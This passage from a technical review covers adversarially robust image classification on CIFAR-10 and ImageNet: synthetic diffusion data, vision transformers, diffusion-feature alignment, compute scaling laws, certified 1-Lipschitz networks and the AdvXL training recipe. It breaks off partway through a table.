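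Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, changed the loss instead. They proved that the KL divergence in TRADES is equivalent to the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels, and then modified this sum. One modification removes an asymmetry in how training optimises the two predictions that the loss compares. Their WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 67.73% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' network, but its clean accuracy is 0.28 points lower. On CIFAR-100, with 50 million images, the new loss raised robust accuracy by 0.35 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

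Both changes helped much less than the better generator had. A gain of 0.4 points is about 40 test images.

### Vision transformers on CIFAR

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Researchers had long thought vision transformers unsuitable for robust classification of small images because they overfit small datasets. The networks in the paper, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2, cut each CIFAR image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

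Wu and colleagues stayed close to the recipe of Wang and colleagues, with ten-step TRADES attacks and 80% synthetic images. Their main change was to replace ordinary gradient descent with Lion, a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Under ordinary gradient descent, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy. Lion made almost no difference to WideResNet-28-10, which scored 67.42% with Lion and 67.31% without it, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the transformers' lead.

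The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, with Wang and colleagues' network in the first row.

| Network | Weights | Passes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

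With equal training, ViT-B/2 was 0.6 points more robust than the WideResNet, although it has about a third as many weights and needs 44% less computation per image. ViT-L/2, the best transformer, led the WideResNet by 1.5 points after 2,000 passes. Training it for five times as many passes raised the lead to 4.3 points, so the longer training contributed more than the architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues had also trained a large WideResNet for 10,000 passes, on more and better synthetic images, and it scored 73.71%, which is 1.26 points below ViT-L/2.

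On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 were nearly tied at 42.74% and 42.67% after 2,000 passes, and ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% after 6,000. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ViT-L/2 scored 86.06%, also after 6,000 passes.

The transformers depended heavily on the synthetic images. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 passes on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with 40-step PGD, which gives higher scores than AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone, 73.52% with 80% synthetic images, 73.77% with 90% and 73.56% with synthetic images alone. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to about 94%. They did not train a WideResNet on the same range of mixtures, so the experiment shows that ViTs need a lot of data, but not how much they need to overtake WideResNets.

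No independent group appears to have confirmed the top score, and the transformers are absent from the April 2026 copies of both RobustBench leaderboards. The paper also gives the best result as 74.97% in one place and 74.94% in another, a difference of three test images. There is some outside evidence for ViT-B/2. A later paper by Huang, Chen and Lin lists its accuracy under two further attack budgets, which suggests that they ran the released network, although they may have copied the 71.31% figure. A large correction is unlikely for ordinary adversarially trained networks like these, but the lead over the best WideResNet is small enough that an independent test would be useful.

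### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from noisy images, so its internal features may capture what an image shows in a way that small disturbances don't easily change. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a classifier on images the diffusion model generated and also used these features to guide it.

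Huang and colleagues first tested whether the features are robust by themselves. A linear classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it could not compete with adversarial training against larger ones. They therefore kept adversarial training and added a term to its loss.

1. Attack the image as usual, pass the attacked version through the classifier, and record the features that feed its final layer.
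2. Add a little noise to the original image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model together with its class, and record the activations of a middle layer, averaged over all positions.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small trainable network, the projection head, so that they have the same format as the diffusion model's features.
4. Update the classifier and the projection head to lower the combined loss.

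The combined loss is:

loss = adversarial training loss − λ · cos( P(h(x + δ)), d(x + noise, y) )

Here h gives the classifier's features, P is the projection head and d gives the diffusion model's features. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues used λ = 1.2, so raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.36. The attack changes only the classifier's input, so the added term trains the classifier to keep its features close to a target that the attack cannot change.

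The extra pass through the diffusion model added only about 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. The finished classifier doesn't need the diffusion model.

### Gains from alignment

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The figures with alignment are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.20 points. Many of the figures without alignment come from earlier papers.

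| Network | Synthetic images | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% | 93.26% | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

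Alignment improved both clean and robust accuracy in every case. It added 2.4 points of robust accuracy without synthetic images and between 0.6 and 1.3 points with them. These gains are similar to or slightly larger than those from the new loss of Cui and colleagues, which had lowered clean accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-10 when training included synthetic images. With one million images, the aligned network slightly outperformed an unaligned one trained for twice as many passes (64.09% against 63.96%). On CIFAR-100, also with one million images, alignment raised robust accuracy from 35.72% to 36.27% for WideResNet-28-10 and from 36.52% to 37.43% for ViT-B/2.

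The gains were usually larger against a kind of attack not used in training. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images rose from 66.70% to 69.19%.

For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues generated four million synthetic images with a diffusion model called LightningDiT. They started from networks pretrained with DINOv3, a method that uses no labels, and trained them adversarially for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

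| Network | Synthetic images | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 74.53% | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75% | 76.23% | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 76.86% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Huang and colleagues trained both versions themselves here, so the comparison is cleaner than on CIFAR-10. Without alignment, the synthetic images raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 points for ViT-B/16, and alignment had a smaller effect. Alignment helped more when ViT-B/16 started from random weights, raising robust accuracy from 48.06% to 50.24%.

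### Why diffusion features work as a target

Other alignment targets helped less or did harm. Huang and colleagues trained the feature-producing part of the EDM network to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Aligning with this network lowered robust accuracy to 62.62%, from 63.35% without alignment, so exposure to noise is not enough to produce the benefit. Adversarial training collapsed within a few passes when the target features came from DINOv3, MAE or CLIP, which are general-purpose image models, even when λ was only 0.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator that had not been adapted to CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%, a gain of only about twice the standard deviation between runs.

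Huang and colleagues also trained the diffusion model's own encoder adversarially as a classifier. Without synthetic images, the encoder reached 55.76% robust accuracy, two points less than the aligned WideResNet-34-10. Each pass took 35% longer than in ordinary adversarial training.

### Features and synthetic images help in different ways

For ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, the gains from alignment and synthetic images almost add up. Alignment added 2.4 points without synthetic images and 2.1 with them, which suggests that it teaches the classifier something synthetic images don't. The gains overlapped more for ViT-B/16, where adding synthetic images reduced the gain from alignment from 1.3 points to 0.7.

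The classifiers' internal features also changed differently. Huang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the features and counted how many of the strongest directions a network must keep to retain 99% of its clean accuracy. They also counted how many give the highest robust accuracy, which rises and then falls as more directions are added, probably because attacks exploit the weaker ones. The table gives both counts for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

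| Training | Directions for clean accuracy | Directions for best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

Synthetic images concentrated class information in fewer directions, while alignment spread it over more. The effect of alignment is clearest in the second column, where alignment roughly doubled the count with or without synthetic images. Synthetic images hardly changed that count.

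Another test used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a classifier's features from a small selection of learned components. Synthetic images and alignment both made the features easier to rebuild, but only alignment clearly increased the variety of directions among the components selected for each image. These measurements support the claim that the two methods act differently, but they are correlations and don't prove that the more varied features cause the extra robustness.

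Huang and colleagues also question whether realism is the main reason synthetic images help. They cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, which might explain why the networks need fewer directions. They did not test this idea by training on easy and hard images of equal quality.

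## Scaling laws for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

By 2023, larger networks, more synthetic images and longer training had each raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each requires computation, but nobody had worked out how best to divide a fixed amount among them. Developers of language models approach such questions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict loss from network size and the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such formulas for adversarial training and added a variable for the quality of synthetic images. They used the formulas to choose the settings for the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and to estimate how far the same approach could raise robust accuracy.

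### The grid of training runs

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from WideResNet-28-4 with 6 million weights to WideResNet-82-16 with 316 million. The training recipe was close to that of Wang and colleagues, with the TRADES loss, ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues generated training images at seven levels of quality. They ran EDM with five, six, seven, ten and twenty sampling steps, and added two newer generators: PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, and a diffusion model guided by a second network that classifies images as real or synthetic. The FID ranged from 35.54 for five-step EDM to 1.65 for the guided model. They trained every network on 5, 10 and 30 million images at each quality level, and also on 70 and 100 million at four of the seven levels. This gave 232 combinations of network, image quality and dataset size, and the experiments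 took more than 10²² FLOPs in total.

Each run in the grid trained only on synthetic images and, apart from rare repeats, used each image once. The number of images is therefore also the number of times the network processed an image in training, so the results show the effect of adding new images. Wang and colleagues had mixed in real images and reused the synthetic ones.

To compare the networks, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test set with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the TRADES loss and the robust accuracy. This attack takes much less computation than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one point higher.

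### The compute that a run takes

With N for the number of weights and D for the number of images, the training compute is:

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 · N · D

This was accurate to within 1% for every run. The usual constant for language models is 6, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and an ordinary update takes the work of three forward passes. The constant is larger here for two reasons. A convolutional filter slides over the image, so each weight of a WideResNet acts at about 145 positions on average, and a TRADES update with ten attack steps takes the work of 27 forward passes. Multiplying 2 by 145 and by 27 gives about 7,830.

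### Three ways to fit the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the results in three ways. The simplest, the envelope method, uses the runs for one generator at a time. For each amount of compute, they found the run that had reached the lowest loss and recorded its network size and number of images. They then fitted a power law to each of these quantities, so that a tenfold increase in compute always multiplies a given quantity by the same factor.

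The additive formula splits the loss into three parts:

L = A / Nᵖ + B′ / D^q + E′

The first part is the loss that comes from a network that is too small, and it shrinks as N grows. The second comes from having too few images and shrinks as D grows. The floor, E′, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Image quality enters through two of the constants:

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = B · (1 + FID)^−0.28

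The fitted values are A = 6.69, p = 0.24, B = 9.89, q = 0.23 and E = 0.48. With the best images (FID 1.65), E′ is 0.56 and B′ is 7.5. At an FID of 6.79, E′ rises to 0.67 and B′ falls to 5.6. Worse images therefore raise the floor, E′, and reduce the improvement available from adding more images.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the five basic constants from the 40 runs on the best images, and the two exponents for quality from three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two generators they left out of the fit. The formula fitted poorly when they included the images from five-step EDM.

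The bottleneck formula handles those images too. It keeps the term for network size but replaces the one for data with:

( B / D + (Q · FID)^(k/q) )^q

When D is small, B / D dominates and more images help. As D grows, B / D shrinks, but the whole term can't fall below (Q · FID)^k. With the fitted constants, this limit is 0.43 for five-step EDM and 0.07 for the best images. A network trained on poor images therefore stops benefiting from more images much earlier.

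A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy under the 40-step attack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

A 0.01 reduction in loss thus corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points in accuracy. For the runs on the best images, the line explains 98% of the variation in accuracy.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Wang and colleagues' best network has 267 million weights and was trained on 100 million image presentations. At 7,822 FLOPs per weight per presentation, training took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With the same compute, a network with 79 million weights could train on 338 million presentations.

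The table applies the additive formula to three ways of allocating this budget, assuming images with an FID of 1.65. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Weights | Image presentations | Loss from network size | Loss from limited data | Floor | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,335 million | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.739 |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
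| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.733 |

The largest network has a lower loss from its size but a much higher loss from limited data, while the smallest has the opposite problem. Compute is divided best between weights and images when adding a little more to either would lower the loss equally. Bartoldson and colleagues put this point at 79 million weights. The rounded constants above give about 93 million, but the predicted losses at the two sizes differ by less than 0.001.

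The loss changes little near the best division of training compute between network size and number of images, so developers can choose a smaller network for little extra training compute. A network with half the optimal number of weights needs slightly more than twice as many images to reach the same loss, which raises training compute by about 10%, but it then takes half as much computation each time someone uses it.

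Under the additive formula, the best number of weights grows as FLOPs^0.48 and the best number of images as FLOPs^0.52, so ten times the compute is best used on about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. This is close to the equal growth that earlier work found best for language models. With the envelope method, more of the extra compute goes into network size. Its exponents for weights and images are 0.56 and 0.43 with PFGM++ images. With five-step EDM images they are 0.73 and 0.27, because adding more of these poor images is a bad use of compute. By all three methods, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its budget.

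### The networks trained on this advice

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained five networks whose sizes fell between those the different methods recommended. In most of these runs, one in eight training images was a real CIFAR-10 image.

WideResNet-82-8, the network with 79 million weights, reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.11% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy beat the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues, with about the same training compute and less than a third of the weights. The network was a demanding test of the additive and bottleneck formulas because it has under 100 million weights and was trained on more than 10 million good images. Bartoldson and colleagues had left such networks out when fitting the formulas, because the smallest ones did worse than the formulas predicted.

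Another network trained on 300 million synthetic images, each used once, and no real ones. The generators that made these images were themselves trained on CIFAR-10. The network reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy, also ahead of the earlier record.

The largest run trained WideResNet-94-16, which has 366 million weights, on 500 million image presentations drawn from 300 million synthetic images plus the real ones. The model reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. By the formula for compute, the run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, seven times as much as the run of Wang and colleagues and six times as much as the largest run in the grid.

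The additive formula predicts a gap of 2.5 points between WideResNet-82-8 and WideResNet-94-16, and the actual gap was 2.1. Its predictions for both networks are about one point too low after allowing for the stronger attack, possibly because the real images improved the training set. The formula works reasonably well slightly beyond the range of the runs used to fit it.

The April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard still ranks the 73.71% network first, ahead of its MeanSparse version. Wu and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.97%, for a vision transformer, but it is unconfirmed. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review, Brau, Piras and colleagues also treat the result of Bartoldson and colleagues as the current record for measured robustness, but they may not have looked for every recent claim because their subject is provably robust networks. The best verified result is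 therefore 73.71%, though the transformer may well be more robust.

### The plateau near 90%

In the additive formula, the floor alone determines the highest accuracy that any network could reach with any number of images. A hypothetical generator with an FID of zero would give a floor of 0.48, which converts to 89.8%. The best images that Bartoldson and colleagues had give a floor of 0.56, which converts to about 84%, so much of the predicted improvement depends on generators that don't exist yet.

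Progress towards the plateau is slow. If weights and images grow in the best proportion, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 370 times as much compute. With the same images, using ten times the compute of the largest run adds about 2.4 points, and another factor of ten adds 1.8.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that human accuracy on attacked images was about 90%. They estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs to match it, even with perfect training images. That much computation would take 25,000 of the best graphics processors available at the time about 3,000 years. Under the additive formula, it would go to training a network of about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images. The team concludes that large gains will have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

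### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The grid covers about three orders of magnitude of compute, from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is four billion times the grid's maximum, so success at six times the maximum is little evidence for it.

The recommendations from the three methods are similar at the scale of the experiments but diverge at larger scales. The next table takes the losses that Bartoldson and colleagues report and converts them to accuracy using their linear relation between the two. A budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 7,000 times that of their largest run.

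| Method | PFGM++ images, 10²⁵ FLOPs | Perfect images, 10²⁵ FLOPs | Perfect images, unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 88% | – | – |
| Additive formula | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Bottleneck formula | 79% | 84% | 87% |

Bartoldson and colleagues think the methods support similar conclusions. That is fair for the choice of network size, but at 10²⁵ FLOPs the predictions for PFGM++ images differ by nine points. The envelope method also has no plateau, because a power law falls towards zero as compute grows. Its predicted loss of 0.50 is already below the additive formula's floor of 0.56 for the same images. A plateau is therefore an assumption of the other two formulas, and the experiments only help to determine its height.

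The bottleneck formula plateaus at 87% even with perfect images, so under that formula no amount of compute would reach 90%. The figure of 10³⁰ FLOPs comes from the additive formula alone. With the same constants, 88% would take about 10²⁸ FLOPs and 89% about 10³¹, so a one-point change in the estimate of human accuracy, which sets the target, changes the required compute about a thousandfold.

Two further extrapolations add uncertainty. First, the straight line from loss to accuracy has to hold down to a loss of 0.48, but the lowest loss in the grid was about 0.73, by the additive formula. The line can't hold indefinitely, since it gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. Second, the lowest FID tested was 1.65, and extrapolating to zero lowers the loss floor by 0.08, which alone raises the predicted accuracy by six points. Even within the tested range, FID is an imperfect guide to how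 useful images are for training.

All the networks in the grid are WideResNets, so the constants may not apply to other architectures. The transformer of Wu and colleagues gives a rough indication of how much the architecture matters. Like WideResNet-94-16, it trained on 500 million image presentations. It has fewer weights, but each one acts on all 256 patches of an image, so its training took roughly 1.5 times as much compute. The additive formula predicts that a WideResNet would gain about half a point from that much extra compute, while the transformer's reported lead is 1.26 points. If the result holds up, changing the architecture gave a small gain beyond that from compute, but far too little to make 90% robust accuracy attainable.

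A better algorithm could lower A and B, so that the same network and images give a lower loss. Lowering both by 10% would reduce the compute needed for any given accuracy by a factor of about 2.5. A better algorithm could also lower the floor, which would raise the plateau. Huang and colleagues' feature alignment is one such improvement, but they didn't vary network size and data systematically enough to show which of these constants it changes. Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast is best read as applying to the 2023 recipe, and they conclude that researchers should look for a different one.

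### An earlier fit of accuracy against compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached an even more pessimistic result a few months earlier. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of these choices:

- four network sizes, from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16;
- the 2018 loss of Mądry and colleagues or TRADES;
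- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps;
- two activation functions, ReLU and the smoother GELU;
- 100 passes through the data, or 400 with weight averaging;
- no synthetic images, or one million from DDPM.

They divided the range of compute into 19 intervals, took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law:

robust accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

The unit of compute affects the constant but not the exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to only 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that adding compute is neither an effective nor an efficient way to make classifiers robust.

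Bartoldson and colleagues gained more from extra compute than Debenedetti and colleagues did. Their largest network used seven times as much compute as that of Wang and colleagues and scored 3.0 points higher. The most likely reason is that they used more synthetic data. Debenedetti and colleagues trained no network on more than one million synthetic images, so extra compute could only go into larger networks, stronger attacks or more passes through the same images. In the additive formula, increasing the number of images from 10 to 100 million lowers the loss by 0.076, while increasing the number of weights from 27 to 267 million lowers it by 0.047. Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute for networks trained on synthetic images.

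Low scores for the networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with the most compute probably flattened the curve further, making compute look less useful than it is. One of their most compute-intensive settings copied a run by Gowal and colleagues, who had reported 63.58% robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%, even after checking their code and settings carefully, and their best network overall reached only 60.14%. They take this as a sign that the published methods are sensitive to small details of the training setup.

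Their equation is also unsuitable for long-range forecasts. It has no plateau, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. With an exponent of 0.01, going from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much compute. With 0.015, at the edge of what rounds to 0.01, it would take about 5 × 10¹¹ times as much. The fit is also loose, explaining 76% of the variation, and Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

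Their experiments are more informative about which choices matter at moderate scale. They trained a separate statistical model to predict a run's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings, and it worked well on held-out runs. The most important settings in its predictions were whether synthetic images were used, which loss was used and how many weights the network had. Without synthetic images, accuracy varied widely with the loss and with weight averaging, but with them these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. This agrees with the additive formula, in which a larger network is worthwhile only once there are enough images.

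### Data and provable robustness

All the results above come from attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) measured the effect of data on networks whose robustness can be proved. Most of these were 1-Lipschitz networks, in which each layer's output never changes by more than its input does in Euclidean distance. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than √2 · ε, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can change the predicted label. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition.

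They used an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, which requires the correct class to lead by 0.20. This budget is much smaller than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and quite different from the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those of Bartoldson and colleagues.

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, doubling the number of passes whenever they halved the number of images so that every run took the same compute. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. When they kept the data fixed and trained for longer, accuracy rose much less and then levelled off. Accuracy depended on data in a similar way for MNIST and CIFAR-100, rising slowly when there was very little data and levelling off as it approached 100%.

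Their networks fit the training images easily. With suitable settings, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at a perturbation budget of 1, but did far worse on the test set. The limiting factor was therefore the amount of data, at least for a training set of this size.

### Why robustness can need so much data

Prach and Lampert also proved that the shortage can be far worse than in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. The number of examples needed grows roughly like the square root of the dimension in that model, but exponentially in Prach and Lampert's example. Each data point in their example has d numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from their pattern. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label.

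An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading the sign of the last number. An attacker can set that number to zero with a tiny perturbation, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule that links the other numbers to the label. A rule with 100% robust accuracy exists, but knowing the label for one pattern of these numbers doesn't help predict the label for another. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 numbers per point. The first 22 can form about 4.2 million patterns, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

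CIFAR-10 also contains faint signals of this kind, though photographs are a less extreme case because similar ones usually have the same label. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis to rank the directions in image space by variance, then trained networks on images that kept only some of those directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
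|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and all after 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The weakest 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test images from them. A robust network can't use them because a small perturbation overwhelms their signal, so it has to rely on the stronger directions, some of which generalize poorly to new images. An ordinary network trained on only the strongest 16 directions fitted 99% of the training images but classified just 43% of the test images correctly. This helps explain why a dataset large enough for accurate classification can be far too small for robust classification.

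### The limits of doubling the data

A constant gain for each doubling means accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of images. Prach and Lampert suggest an explanation based on the distance between a test image and its nearest training image. If images vary in about d* independent ways, this distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d*) for n training images. They estimated d* at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the data brings the nearest training image only about 2.5% closer. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image would need more than 10³¹ images before typical distances fell to about 1. Neural networks generalise better than that, so this estimate illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how many images they would need.

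A gain of five points per doubling of the data can't continue for long. Starting from 62% with 50,000 images, accuracy would reach 100% at about ten million. Prach and Lampert extended their experiment with up to one million of the synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had released. Certified accuracy kept rising, but they had not made their 1-Lipschitz networks larger, so the gains eventually shrank. Another group's more carefully designed network reached 78.1% with one million synthetic images, while five points per doubling would have given about 84%. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight points from synthetic images for networks of this kind, and also doubt that adding data can work indefinitely.

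The additive formula of Bartoldson and colleagues shows the same slowdown at a much larger scale. With the best synthetic data, going from 5 to 10 million images adds about 2.4 points of robust accuracy, and going from 50 to 100 million adds 1.4.

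## Adversarial training at ImageNet scale

The best CIFAR-10 networks learn from synthetic images because suitable real ones are scarce. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, and the web can supply more than a billion similar ones. Computation is the main obstacle to adversarial training on ImageNet, because the images are far larger than CIFAR-10's and training has to compute an adversarial perturbation for each one.

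### Larger images and fewer attack steps

The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but each image has 49 times as many colour values. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 4/255 therefore has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

Most groups train with one to three attack steps instead of ten. Bartoldson and colleagues count a two-step update with the 2018 loss as equivalent to 7 forward passes, compared with 23 for ten steps. Training with short attacks is less likely to collapse at ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that even plain FGSM training didn't collapse there at 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) measured how much accuracy is lost by using short attacks. A small network had 46.4% robust accuracy after training with one step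 and 47.5% with two. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points for the small network and 0.14 for a larger one.

Evaluation is also less thorough than on CIFAR-10. RobustBench uses 5,000 fixed images from the validation set, and AutoAttack's targeted attack tries only nine of the 999 wrong classes for each image.

### Pretrained weights and the convolutional stem

Early attempts to train robust vision transformers on ImageNet did badly. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) traced much of the problem to the heavy data augmentation that ordinary transformer training relies on. To save computation, they compared 32 training setups on 100 of the 1,000 classes. The best setups left out mixup, CutMix and RandAugment (a set of random image edits), increased the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training, and used a stronger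 penalty on large weights. On the full dataset, these changes raised the robust accuracy of a small transformer, XCiT-S12, from 28.70% to 41.78%. Their largest network reached 47.60%.

Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation does help if adversarial training starts from an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. Such a classifier isn't robust, but its low loss on clean images makes the first stage of adversarial training easier. Training ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed when they combined heavy augmentation with random starting weights.

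They also changed the stem, the first part of the network. In a standard vision transformer, the stem processes each 16-by-16-pixel patch in a single operation. The convolutional stem instead uses four small convolutional layers, each of which halves the image's width and height. ConvNeXt starts with 4-by-4-pixel patches, so its new stem needs only two such layers.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

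| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 passes | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Pretrained weights | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The training changes added about 12 points to both ConvNeXts and 12 to 14 to the transformers. Heavy augmentation by itself helped only the ConvNeXts. By the end, ViT-S scored four points higher with the new stem, but some of that gain may come from the 100 extra passes of ordinary training that the networks with new stems had before adversarial training began. In the first row, which has no such difference, the new stem added 2.6 points to ViT-S and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T.

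The stem helped more against attacks that the networks hadn't trained on, though Singh and colleagues don't know why. They tested an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With random starting weights, the stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under the ℓ2 attack and from 8.8% to 18.6% under the ℓ1 attack.

With three attack steps, ConvNeXt-T with the new stem reached 50.16% robust accuracy. It has 29 million weights and beat the 104-million-weight transformer of Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal by 2.6 points. ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million weights, reached 56.28%. Singh and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-B further for a budget of 8/255, and it reached 33.2% at that budget, compared with an earlier best of 28.7%. This is less than half the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget.

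Accuracy rose again on larger test images. A version of ConvNeXt-B trained with two attack steps scored 56.1% on images of 224 by 224 pixels and 57.3% at 256 by 256. A larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but the extra detail apparently helped the network more.

### AdvXL's two training stages

By 2024, the best adversarially trained networks on ImageNet had about 200 million weights and had been trained on its 1.28 million images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) increased the network to one billion weights and the dataset to more than one billion images. Its method, AdvXL, keeps the computation manageable by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks.

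The default procedure has two stages.

1. Shrink the images to 112 by 112 pixels and train on them for a long time, with a single PGD step of 4/255.
2. Train briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three PGD steps of 4/255.

A transformer's computation depends mainly on the number of patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the small image has 49 patches and the full-size one has 196, so the first stage takes about a quarter as much computation per image as training at full size.

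Wang, Li and colleagues tested each choice on ViT-B/16, with 200 passes through ImageNet in the first stage and 20 in the second. The next table compares ways of using fewer patches in the first stage, with robust accuracy measured against 20 steps of PGD.

| Images in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
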